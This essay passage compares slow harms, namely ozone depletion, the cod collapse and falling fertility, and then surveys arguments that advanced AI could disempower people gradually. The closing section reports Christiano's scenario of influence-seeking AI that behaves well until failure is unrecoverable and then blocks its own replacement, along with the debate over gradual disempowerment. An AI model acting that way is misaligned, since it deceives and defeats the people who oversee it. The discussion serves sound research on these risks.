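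The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says countries have since phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. CFCs last for decades, so the ozone recovers slowly. Ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the official 2022 assessment, which WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

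Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials (feedstocks) could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that the parties to the treaty postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting. A year later, the parties could not agree on how to add monitoring stations in regions that have few.

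The recovery is also hard to see from one year to the next, and comparing only 2025 with 2026 would suggest that the treaty was failing. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, mainly because an unusually strong ring of winds kept cold air over Antarctica. NOAA (2026) quotes the NASA scientist Paul Newman's estimate that that hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

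### Why ozone was easier to protect than cod

Spray-can makers could replace CFCs with cheap hydrocarbons or a hand pump. Substitutes for refrigerators took longer to develop, but the total cost was still small compared with the expected benefit. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the US Environmental Protection Agency expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even a tenth of those benefits would have been about 17 times the cost. The agency also expected the country to gain if it made the cuts alone, so American officials didn't have to rely on other countries to do the same.

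A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell the substitutes. By contrast, the government had to tell thousands of fishermen to stop catching cod, and these fishermen could vote and had nothing else to sell.

Neither the number of governments involved nor who stood to benefit can explain the different results. Canada controlled most of the cod stock by itself, whereas protecting the ozone layer eventually took every country in the world. Newfoundlanders would have been the first to gain from a larger cod stock, but most of the people whom the Montreal Protocol will save from skin cancer had not been born in 1987.

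The harm from ozone loss was also easier to explain. People already knew about sunburn and skin cancer, and after 1985 they could see the hole on a map. With cod, experts disagreed until 1989 about whether the stock was shrinking.

The cost of acting explains the results in the ozone and cod cases better than the speed of the harm does. The forecast damage to the ozone layer would have taken most of a century, and nobody could see or feel it, yet the United States banned most CFC sprays within four years of the first warning. The northern cod stock collapsed within a few years, and Canadian ministers acted too late even though they had annual measurements of it.

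Two famous cases can't show how much slowness matters in general. Governments agreed on their deepest cuts in CFCs only after scientists had found a large, unexpected loss of ozone, so the ozone layer might have fared worse if it had thinned evenly everywhere. The cod also suffered from a different kind of slowness. Scientists needed years of extra data to discover their mistake, and trawlers meanwhile kept fishing under quotas based on the old estimates.

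## Falling fertility: a trend overlooked, or one that people do not count as a harm

Falling fertility should be one of the easiest slow trends to notice, because most rich countries register every birth and publish the total each year. Fisheries scientists, by contrast, had to estimate the number of cod from samples. Falling fertility also differs from the loss of a forest or a fish stock in that people disagree about whether it is a harm.

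Demographers usually measure fertility by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and had children at today's rate for each age. Replacement level, the rate that keeps a population constant without migration, is about 2.1 where few people die young. It is above 2 because women give birth to about 105 boys for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can have children. According to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the world's rate fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, and more than half of all countries and areas are now below 2.1.

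### Fewer children in a growing population

If the total fertility rate stays at F, the *n*th generation from now will be (F/2.1)^*n* times the size of today's. At a rate of 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, so a thousand people have 667 children, 444 grandchildren and 296 great-grandchildren. With 30 years between generations, that is a decline of about 1.3 percent a year, well below the rate at which Rejeski thought the public starts to notice.

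Meanwhile, the total population can keep rising because of population momentum, the growth that continues while earlier large generations are still having children. On a hypothetical island, everyone has their children at 30 and dies at 90. Each generation used to be twice as large as the one before, but fertility suddenly falls to 1.4 children per woman and stays there.

| Years after the fall | Aged 0–29 | Aged 30–59 | Aged 60–89 | Total |
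|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 1,750 |
| 30 | 667 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,167 |
| 60 | 444 | 667 | 1,000 | 2,111 |
| 90 | 296 | 444 | 667 | 1,407 |

After 60 years, the youngest group is less than half its original size, but the island still has 21 percent more people than when fertility fell. Over the next 30 years, the population shrinks by a third. A primary school teacher would notice the change within ten years, but an islander who judged by the crowds in the market would see nothing wrong for most of a lifetime.

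The UN expects population momentum to account for 79 percent of world population growth up to 2054, adding about 1.4 billion people. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will keep rising until the late 2050s.

Migration within a country can also hide the trend. In the first nine months of 2026, South Korea had 48,975 more deaths than births, but in Seoul births outnumbered deaths in all three quarters, according to the Korean news report *1~9월 출생아 14.3% 늘어 역대 최대…서울·경기 주도* (Kim, 2026). Young adults move to the capital, so the people who write most of the country's news live where a disproportionate share of its babies are born.

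### This year's births and a lifetime's children

The size of the next generation depends on completed fertility, the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. Nobody can measure it until those women are nearly 50. The total fertility rate is available immediately, but it reflects when people have children as well as how many they have.

The blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) gives the example of a woman who has children at 25 and 34 instead of at 25 and 27. She has two children either way, but waiting lowers the total fertility rate in the year she is 27 and raises it in the year she is 34.

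If a whole population keeps postponing, the rate stays low for as long as the postponement lasts. Roughly,

total fertility rate ≈ completed fertility × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the number of years by which the average age at birth rises each year. Suppose every woman has two children, but that age rises by a tenth of a year annually. Ten calendar years then contain only about nine years' worth of births, and the total fertility rate is 1.8. When the average age stops rising, the rate returns to 2 although nobody has changed her mind about how many children she wants.

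A government with a low fertility rate has a respectable reason to wait, because low rates have recovered before. In the 1990s, fertility fell below 1.3 children per woman in much of southern, central and eastern Europe, and it rose in most of those countries in the following decade, largely because the shift towards later births slowed. But *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) found that most such recoveries did not last. By 2006, fertility had fallen below 1.5 in 55 countries and territories. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped back below 1.5.

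Completed fertility gives even less reason to expect a recovery. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2026) found 24 countries where it had fallen below 1.9, and no later generation of women in any of them got back to 2.1. The 24 cases are not independent, because the countries went through many of the same changes in the same few decades, but even one exception would have been encouraging.

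Geruso and Spears also found that, in countries with good records, childlessness explains only 37 percent of the fall in completed fertility between women born in 1956 and those born in 1976. Most of the fall came from parents having fewer children, which is harder to notice than a friend having none.

### When the world's population will peak

The UN's 2024 revision projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It was still the latest revision on the UN Population Division's website in November 2026.

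The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier peak, of about 9 billion people around 2056. "As of 2026, humanity is likely below replacement fertility," they write in the abstract of their August 2026 paper *Terra Incognita*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they put replacement level for the whole world nearer 2.2 than 2.1 because more children die in poor countries.

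For the world's population to peak at 9 billion, fertility would have to drop well below replacement level worldwide, and soon. The UN estimates that even if every country went straight to replacement level, momentum alone would take the population to about 9.6 billion by 2054.

Part of the evidence is that recent UN forecasts of births have been too high. In 37 countries with good statistics, parents had about 1.65 million fewer babies than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. The UN had therefore projected nearly 18 million births in these countries, roughly an eighth of the world's total, so the claim about humanity as a whole also depends on countries with poorer records. Many of those are in Africa, where women still have 4.1 children on average, according to the Population Reference Bureau (PRB).

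Fernández-Villaverde suggested in an interview with Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that the UN is slow to change because it spent 60 years warning of a population bomb. A more technical explanation is that the UN's model pulls very low fertility rates back towards a higher long-term level, and its designers first estimated that pull from 21 countries where fertility had recovered, 19 of them in Europe. The UN has also revised its views, and puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier.

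Ciganda and colleagues used past data to compare the UN's model with a neural network trained only on countries' earlier birth rates. Over 15 years the two were about equally accurate overall, but the network did better where fertility was already very low. The network forecasts small recoveries by 2038 in the countries with the lowest fertility, and further declines in those just above 1.5 children per woman. On that evidence, the UN probably overestimates the recovery, though the most drastic forecasts are probably too low.

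### From too few births to too many, and back

People have worried about low fertility before. In 1935 the British statistician Enid Charles calculated that if fertility and mortality kept falling, England and Wales would have fewer than 5 million people a century later. The baby boom followed, and more than 60 million people live there now.

By the 1960s people worried instead about overpopulation. World population was growing by about 2 percent a year, faster than ever before and a rate that would double it in 35 years. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death". Famines in that decade killed a few million. According to *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* (Fernandez-Villaverde, 2024), Ehrlich also suggested adding chemicals to drinking water to sterilise people.

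Population growth builds up over generations, so the success of Ehrlich's book is hard to reconcile with the idea that slow trends don't concern people. But he made the trend look fast by predicting famine within ten years. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that professional demographers at the time were unimpressed, and that Ehrlich had relied on the birth rate per 1,000 people, which stays high in a young population even after women start having fewer children. In the 1960s, the momentum that now hides a decline in fertility could make fertility look higher than it was.

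Governments acted on the alarm. In the 1970s China ran a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. The economist Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues estimate that it caused about 31 percent of the country's fall in fertility before 1980. They also estimate that it led to about 180,000 additional "missing girls", whom parents neglected or perhaps killed because they wanted sons. The one-child policy began after fertility had already dropped from about 6 births per woman to 2.75. The government kept it until 2015, more than twenty years after fertility had fallen below replacement level.

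### Japan's "1.57 shock"

Japan's fertility fell below replacement level in 1974. In July of that year a national population conference urged couples to have no more than two children.

The public became alarmed in 1990, when Japan's government announced that the previous year's fertility rate had been 1.57. Newspapers called it the "1.57 shock". The previous record low was 1.58, in 1966, a "Fire Horse" year in the traditional calendar, when many couples avoided having a baby because of a superstition that girls born that year would bring their husbands bad luck. Fertility recovered to 2.23 in 1967, but no such superstition explained the 1989 rate.

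A fall in the fertility rate from 1.58 to 1.57 has no special demographic significance. Japan's rate had already been below replacement for 15 years, though it had stayed above 1.57. But now people had a memorable number to compare it with, the 1966 rate of 1.58. This resembles the experiments in which a graph of frozen and unfrozen winters made more impression than a graph of temperatures. In both cases the more striking presentation conveyed real information, in Japan's case because the 1966 rate was known to be abnormal.

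Japan's government responded with the Angel Plan of 1994, which expanded childcare, and with a series of later programmes. The fertility rate fell to 1.26 in 2005, recovered to 1.45 in 2015 and fell again to 1.15 in 2024. The Japanese have known about their low fertility for 36 years, so ignorance can explain the delay before 1990 but not what has happened since.

### What South Korea spent

South Korea took longer to change course. Its fertility fell below replacement level in 1983, but it officially stopped discouraging births only in 1996 and adopted its first national plan to encourage them in 2006. In 2022 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that the country had spent 280 trillion won, about $200 billion, on the problem over 16 years. The total fertility rate fell from 1.13 in 2006 to 0.72 in 2023.

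The total overstates what was spent on raising fertility, because officials counted many programmes that had little to do with having children. A Korea Development Institute analysis found that only half of the roughly 47 trillion won budgeted for 2023 addressed low fertility directly. Nobody knows how far the rate would have fallen without the spending, so its decline doesn't prove that money doesn't work.

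South Korea's fertility rate then began to rise, reaching 0.75 in 2024 and about 0.80 in 2025. Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) reports that births had risen for 27 months in a row by September 2026, and that the total for the first nine months was 218,896, up 14.3 percent from a year earlier, the fastest growth since records began in 1981. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) puts the fertility rate for the third quarter at 0.90.

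The statistics ministry attributes the rise in births to more marriages, a growing number of people in their thirties and warmer attitudes towards having children. Most of the rise came from women having more births on average that year, rather than from the growing number of people in their thirties. Births in the third quarter grew by 12.1 percent, and the total fertility rate, which does not depend on the number of women, grew by about 11 percent.

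It is unclear whether they will have more children over their lifetimes. Some couples may be having babies they put off during the pandemic. Marriages fell by 11.7 percent in September, which could mean fewer births later, although the autumn holiday was in September this year and left fewer days for registering a marriage. Over the nine months, marriages were still up 3.4 percent. Even if the fertility rate stayed at 0.90, each generation would be 43 percent of the size of the one before.

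Singapore has also spent heavily, committing close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, and its fertility rate fell from 0.97 in 2024 to 0.87 in 2025. Romania tried compulsion, banning abortion in 1966 and making contraception almost unobtainable. Its fertility rate nearly doubled within a year but soon fell again, and Geruso and Spears report no effect on how many children women had over their lifetimes.

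One reason payments achieve so little may be that money is only part of the problem. In *Babies and the Macroeconomy* (2024), the economist Claudia Goldin links the lowest birth rates to countries that grew rich very quickly. Women there gained careers within a generation or two, while men's and grandparents' expectations about who does the housework changed more slowly. If she is right, a baby bonus leaves the main obstacle in place.

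### How many dependants a worker has

Ageing is the most familiar objection to low fertility. On the imaginary island, once the population is shrinking steadily, each generation is *q* = F/2.1 times the size of the one before. For every person aged 30 to 59 there are *q* younger people and 1/*q* older ones, so the number of dependants per worker is

*q* + 1/*q*

| Total fertility rate | Younger people per worker | Older people per worker | All dependants per worker |
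|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.4 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 2.33 | 2.76 |

The island example exaggerates the burden, since most people start work long before 30. If people work from 20 to 65 and die at 85, the totals are lower but rise in nearly the same proportions. Each worker then supports about 8 percent more dependants at a fertility rate of 1.4 than at replacement level, and about 38 percent more at 0.9.

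So a moderately low rate costs surprisingly little by this measure, because having fewer children to raise offsets much of the cost of having more pensioners. This supports the view of the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The most developed countries have declining birth rates, endangering their economies* (2026), they argue that low fertility will probably last and can be sustainable and even economically desirable. In practice, the offset isn't complete. Parents pay for much of what children need, while taxpayers cover most pensions and hospital care, so a government may struggle even if households as a whole are no worse off. The argument is also much weaker for South Korea than for France.

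The early years of a fertility decline can feel prosperous. In the first table, the number of dependants per worker falls from 2.5 to about 1.2 in the first 30 years and then climbs back to nearly 2.2. Voters who judge the decline by their own experience would have good reason to welcome it at first.

### The case that depopulation is a loss

In *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Geruso argue that a shrinking world population would mean fewer new ideas as well as fewer workers. An idea, unlike a loaf of bread, doesn't run out when more people use it. A large population also makes it worth paying for things with a high fixed cost, such as a drug for a rare disease.

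The economist Charles Jones has worked out how serious the loss of ideas could be. Suppose a constant share of people do research and each generation is two-thirds the size of the last. All the research ever done from now on would amount to

1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + … = 3

generations' worth at today's numbers, however long humanity survived. With a constant population there would be no such limit. But the share of people who do research is not fixed. Many talented children in poor countries still get no chance to become scientists, and educating more of them could make up for falling numbers for several generations.

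About 120 billion people have been born so far. Geruso and Spears (2023) calculate that if the world settled at the fertility of the United States, fewer than 30 billion more would be born, and humanity would be "four-fifths over". The calculation extends current rates for centuries, as Enid Charles did with the rates of her time in 1935.

Small groups with large families could also make the calculation wrong. The Amish, a religious farming community in North America, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. If that continued for 200 years, there would be more than 400 million of them. It probably won't, since farmland is limited and some children leave. But a forecast in which nobody's fertility recovers has to assume that all such groups will shrink or become like everyone else.

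Birth statistics cannot settle whether unlived lives count as a harm, because that is a question of values. Spears and Geruso think that a good life is worth having and that the world is poorer without it. Others hold that a harm needs a victim, and that someone who was never conceived has lost nothing. This second view differs from discounting the future, because a person can give a child born in 2126 as much weight as a child alive today and still see no duty to bring that child into existence.

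### The case that fewer people would be welcome

Much of the decline comes from changes that few people want to undo. Fewer children die, so parents no longer have extra children in case they lose some. Women have more education, better jobs and reliable contraception, and some may be living the life their grandmothers wanted, with two children instead of seven.

Fernández-Villaverde, among the most worried economists, agrees that there would be gains. People would put less pressure on natural resources, and fast-growing cities could stop building in a hurry and repair what they have. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, also cites the economist Adair Turner on the possible economic benefits. She wrote for Population Connection, an advocacy group that Ehrlich helped to found in 1968 as Zero Population Growth.

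The environmental argument is weaker than it first appears, at least for the climate. About three-quarters of the people who will live in the United States in 2050 are already alive, so a 10 percent fall in births would reduce that year's population by about 2.5 percent. The missing people would mostly be children, who cause few emissions. Kuruc (2026) makes this calculation and adds that a smaller economy would have to spend a larger share of its income on anything with a high fixed cost, such as carbon capture. His argument is about timing, so it has less force for harms that depend on population size over centuries, such as the loss of wild habitat to farms.

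Spears and Geruso do not want governments to force anyone to have children, and they separate what the world should do about depopulation from how many children a particular couple should have. Kritik Bakis' *The Depopulation Panic* objects that the two questions can't be kept apart, because world population is the sum of those private choices. The arithmetic is right, but a town's traffic is also the sum of private journeys, and the town can build a railway without telling anyone where to go. It is harder to say whether any policy could raise birth rates without coercion, and the record of Japan, South Korea and Singapore gives little reason for confidence.

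### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that people fail to see the harm because they share the culture that causes it. He makes this argument in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and in many posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

In Hanson's view, cultures evolve somewhat as species do. People copy customs without knowing what they are for, and over the centuries groups with harmful customs die out or imitate more successful neighbours. This worked, he argues, when the world held many thousands of small peasant cultures that often suffered famine, plague and war. Those cultures have since merged into a few large ones whose elites have much in common. Wealth and peace let a culture with harmful customs survive for a long time, while activists change customs faster than ever. With little variety, weak selection and rapid change, customs will tend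 to drift away from what keeps a culture going. Low fertility is his main example. People don't notice the drift, and call it progress, because they judge each change by values that have drifted too.

This is close to Linton's remark about the deep-sea fish and fits generational amnesia. Someone who grew up among families of one or two children may think a family of five is odd without having decided that small families are better.

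It also risks Lodge's mistake with the ether. If people's approval of small families is taken only as a sign of how far they have drifted, nothing they say can count against the theory. Hanson has a better defence than Lodge did, since birth records don't depend on anyone's opinion. But the records show only that fertility is low, not whether the cause is drift or something else, such as cheaper contraception or more expensive housing.

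Evidence from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick is relevant here but inconclusive. They looked for a common pattern in the fertility of 236 countries since 1950 and found that it peaked in 1978. Trends specific to each country now drive the decline, and 219 of those trends are downward. If a single world culture were drifting, one might expect the common pattern to matter more. But so many separate trends are unlikely to be downward by chance, and a shared cause that reached countries at different speeds might produce this result. They concluded that none of the usual explanations, such as income, housing and women's education, fits. They conjecture that the cause is "modernity itself", which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

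Hanson's standard is also open to dispute. By "maladaptive" he means that a culture's customs will leave it with fewer members in the long run. A woman with one child and a career she loves may understand this and still prefer her own values to those of a culture that would outbreed hers. She would be making a mistake only if she also wanted her values to survive and hadn't noticed that they might not. Many people probably do want that, so Hanson's concern is relevant to them.

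### What the polls can and can't show

Fernández-Villaverde wrote in 2024 that world fertility had fallen below replacement level "largely unnoticed". Polls show that Americans are not very worried about falling birth rates, but this does not mean they are unaware of them.

In June 2025, AP-NORC asked 1,158 American adults about families and birth rates. Only 28 percent called declining birth rates a major problem, according to Scary Mommy's *Don't Tell Me What To Do*. AP-NORC's *Few concerned with declining birthrates, but many worry about the costs* (2025) reports that 12 percent thought encouraging families to have more children should be a high priority for the federal government, and 62 percent thought it should be a low one. About half wanted the government to give high priority to the cost of childcare.

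In a survey of 8,750 adults three months later, 53 percent said that the country would suffer if fewer people chose to have children, up from 47 percent a year earlier (Pew Research Center, *Growing share of Americans say fewer people having kids would negatively impact*, 2025). The two polls give different impressions but are compatible, because a person can expect a somewhat negative effect without calling it a major problem, particularly when thinking about the cost of childcare.

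Neither poll measured what people knew about the trend. The closest thing to such a test is a question that the Swedish foundation Gapminder asked people in 14 countries in 2017. There were about 2 billion children in the world, and respondents chose whether the UN expected 2, 3 or 4 billion in 2100. Fewer than a third chose the correct answer, 2 billion, which is worse than random guessing.

That looks like real ignorance, of the kind that an outdated picture of the world would produce, since 4 billion would have been a sensible guess for someone who last read about population in the 1970s. But it concerns a forecast for the whole planet. People may be much better informed about local changes, such as a nearby school closing for lack of pupils.

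Some direct evidence points to differing values. AP-NORC found that a majority of respondents had no preference about how many children families should have. Only 20 percent of men and 9 percent of women thought it would be bad for the country if families had fewer than two. Many respondents may not have considered the effects over several generations of families averaging fewer than two children, but most evidently see family size as a private matter.

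In the Pew survey, 56 percent wanted the federal government to have no role in encouraging births, including 63 percent of women and 48 percent of men. Since 53 percent expected harm, at least 9 percent of adults must both expect harm and want the government to stay out, and the true figure is probably much higher. These people have noticed the trend and think it is bad, but they may doubt that the government can do anything about it, or fear what it would do if it tried. China's campaign and Romania's ban on abortion are good reasons for that fear.

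Low support for "encouraging births" also understates support for policies that help parents. Most people in the AP-NORC poll favoured paid family leave, and many favoured free or low-cost daycare. A government could propose these policies without first convincing the public that the population was about to shrink.

An experiment could separate these explanations better than another opinion poll. Researchers would ask people what they think has happened to fertility, then show half of them the correct figures and explain how low fertility compounds over generations and how population momentum delays its effects. They would then ask everyone how concerned they are and which remedies they support. If concern rose sharply among those who had seen the figures, ignorance would explain much of the current lack of concern. If concern rose but support for government action did not, distrust would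 be the better explanation. If those who had seen the figures were no more concerned than the rest, they would disagree with Spears and Geruso about what is worth worrying about.

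## How advanced AI could cause a catastrophe gradually

Some AI researchers think people could gradually lose control of their societies by handing one task after another to AI systems that do it better or more cheaply. As with falling birth rates, the change would come from millions of separate decisions, most of them sensible. It wouldn't require the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover, in which a very capable AI system outwits the people who built it and seizes power.

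### Getting what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an early version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train AI systems by trial and error and keep whatever scores well, which requires a goal they can measure. For example, a campaign can measure whether Bob votes for Alice, but it can't easily measure whether she would help create the kind of society he wants. Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between how well institutions pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, so they would get ever better at hitting targets that only roughly represent what people care about.

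Reported crime is one of his examples. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. If the police prevent 100 burglaries, reports fall from 500 to 450. If they instead make reporting so tedious that a fifth of the victims who would have reported give up, reports fall to 400, although the number of burglaries stays the same. A system that judges its methods by the number of reports will choose to make reporting tedious.

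Officials can already understate the number of burglaries, and auditors can catch them by asking a sample of residents whether they have been burgled. Christiano expected people to keep correcting bad targets for a while. He argued that the work would eventually become too complex for them, and they would have to leave it to AI systems that pursued easily measured targets of their own.

In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", many people have a vague sense that something is wrong, but there may never be a point when everyone agrees that it is. Incomes do rise for a time, and well-informed people disagree about whether AI is doing anything worse than corporate lobbyists did. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

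He also described a version with a sudden ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, and these would behave well at first because being useful would help them gain it. They would stop behaving well once society could no longer recover from their failure, probably during a war or a serious cyberattack. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people could not then undo the change. With something like 100 billion AI workers running the economy, people would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI workers could stop people from replacing them.

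### Why institutions might stop serving people

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument about what they called gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence over society through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but only because people keep them in line. People do this deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because employers and governments need their work.
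2. AI will be able to replace people in nearly all of that work, including the thinking, and organisations that use it will outcompete those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will respond less to their votes and purchases.
4. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so people who lose their hold on one will find it harder to defend the others.
5. Together, these losses could leave people unable to command resources or change course, perhaps permanently.

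Kulveit and colleagues point out that people can easily overlook how much they gain from being needed, because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

The government of an imaginary country raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. Companies then replace most of their workers with AI. Ten years later the government raises $150 billion a year, but only $15 billion of it comes from taxes on wages, and the rest comes from companies that run on AI. A month-long general strike would once have cost the government $5.8 billion in wage taxes, about 6 percent of its yearly revenue. Now it would cost $1.25 billion, less than 1 percent.

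The country still holds elections, and at first the extra revenue pays for better pensions. Then a hot summer leaves too little electricity for both homes and data centres. The minister in charge has more reason to cut off homes, which would lose the government little besides popularity, because cutting off the data centres would lose the money for the pensions. The AI companies can pay for campaigns to keep the data centres running, and AI systems write most of the news about the dispute. If crowds gather, the government can use automated police, so it doesn't have to rely on officers to obey. A later government that wanted to reverse these changes would need revenue and expertise that only the AI companies could supply.

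*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or other resources instead of its citizens' labour. The paper wrongly includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. They are better examples of governments that keep many citizens comfortable while giving them little say. Norway's oil, however, did not undo its democracy, which was already well established. All these countries still need people to staff their armies and offices, so none of them shows what a government would do if it did not need them.

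The paper proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. The money could replace lost wages. But the tax would also make the state more dependent on AI companies, and citizens more dependent on the state.

The loss might not be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegation alone doesn't meet that standard, since people routinely delegate decisions and keep the power to change the rules. In the imaginary country, citizens who could still shut down the data centres and run things themselves would be able to regain their influence, but this might not be possible for their grandchildren, who had never learned to run a power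 station or a tax office.

### How small harms might add up to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt, enormous event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from many less severe harms that weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

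Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made fakes have wrecked public debate, criminals break into homes through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Nobody trusts official information, and governments facing their own crises fail to cooperate and slide into wars.

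Modest harms could combine to make a catastrophe much more likely. Suppose a country gets through a major blackout if at least one of three things holds up: its banks, its people's trust in emergency instructions, or help from its neighbours. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, all three will fail in 1 out of 1,000 blackouts. If years of smaller harms have raised each chance to 40 percent, all three will fail in 64 out of 1,000. Making each safeguard four times as likely to fail therefore makes a collapse 64 times as likely. A collapse would be even more likely if one failure helped to cause the next.

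Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but the world recovered, partly because the same connections helped distribute vaccines. Her argument is weakest on why a collapse would be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a collapse, because people could lose control while remaining numerous and well fed, but they have to explain why those people wouldn't take control back.

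Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In both, society drifts towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, fight over AI and sometimes reverse course, and he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Christiano had allowed for popular movements against AI, but expected them to be badly directed. Jedlička's criticism makes an unopposed drift towards catastrophe less plausible, but it doesn't make a good outcome much more likely, since a country in bitter conflict over AI may govern it worse.

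### Whether owners and honest advisers would prevent it

Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, criticized Kulveit and colleagues' argument in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the companies and receive their income. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent and distribute the revenue. He also argues that if developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, leaders will have truthful AI advisers that are far more capable than any human and will warn them before they lose control.

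Davidson therefore thinks a few people gaining nearly all the power is much more likely than everyone losing it. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For most citizens the difference would be small. The pensioner whose electricity goes off in the hot summer has lost her influence whether the data centres serve a dozen billionaires or nobody.

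Replying in the comments, Kulveit argued that property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, so people who lived on dividends or public payments would need the state's goodwill more than ever. Someone can also keep formal power without real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has little say over how much it collects or how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power subtly, since Charles I was executed and his son James II was deposed. The monarchy is therefore good evidence that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not that rulers give up power without noticing.

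Kulveit also disputed the idea that people with money will keep culture serving their interests, because culture shapes what they want to buy. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that people may never feel they have lost control of their culture, since they would judge the change by tastes that AI had already altered. That is possible, but, as with Lodge's ether, even a contented public would count as evidence for the theory. A fairer test would judge the change by a standard fixed in advance, such as what people had written ten years earlier about the lives they hoped to lead.

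Davidson doubts that competition would force leaders to give up control, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year while both respect a limit on AI. A country that cheats gains 5 points in the first year, but only 1 a year after the deal breaks down, so over ten years it gets 14 points instead of 30. But if cheating once wins a permanent lead worth 5 points a year, the cheater gets 50. Repeated dealings therefore protect an agreement only if the cheated side can still retaliate. It must also be able to detect cheating, and Davidson concedes that countries might not let a rival's AI inspect their own.

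He adds that people might be wrong to keep decisions from an AI wiser and less selfish than they are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly accepts that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. It compares this to airline passengers, who choose where to go without flying the plane, though the comparison holds only as long as passengers can change airlines.

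A sudden disaster may also come first. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz regards gradual disempowerment as a danger even if the world survives the faster ones. Davidson concludes that most work on it can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it unfolds and will have AI to help them. But if Christiano is right that the change would be hard to undo, people may understand the problem best when they can do little about it.

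### What people hand over now

Several studies from 2026 examine how individuals hand tasks to AI. They can test the idea that people will give up control without much thought, but they can't show whether a whole society is losing influence.

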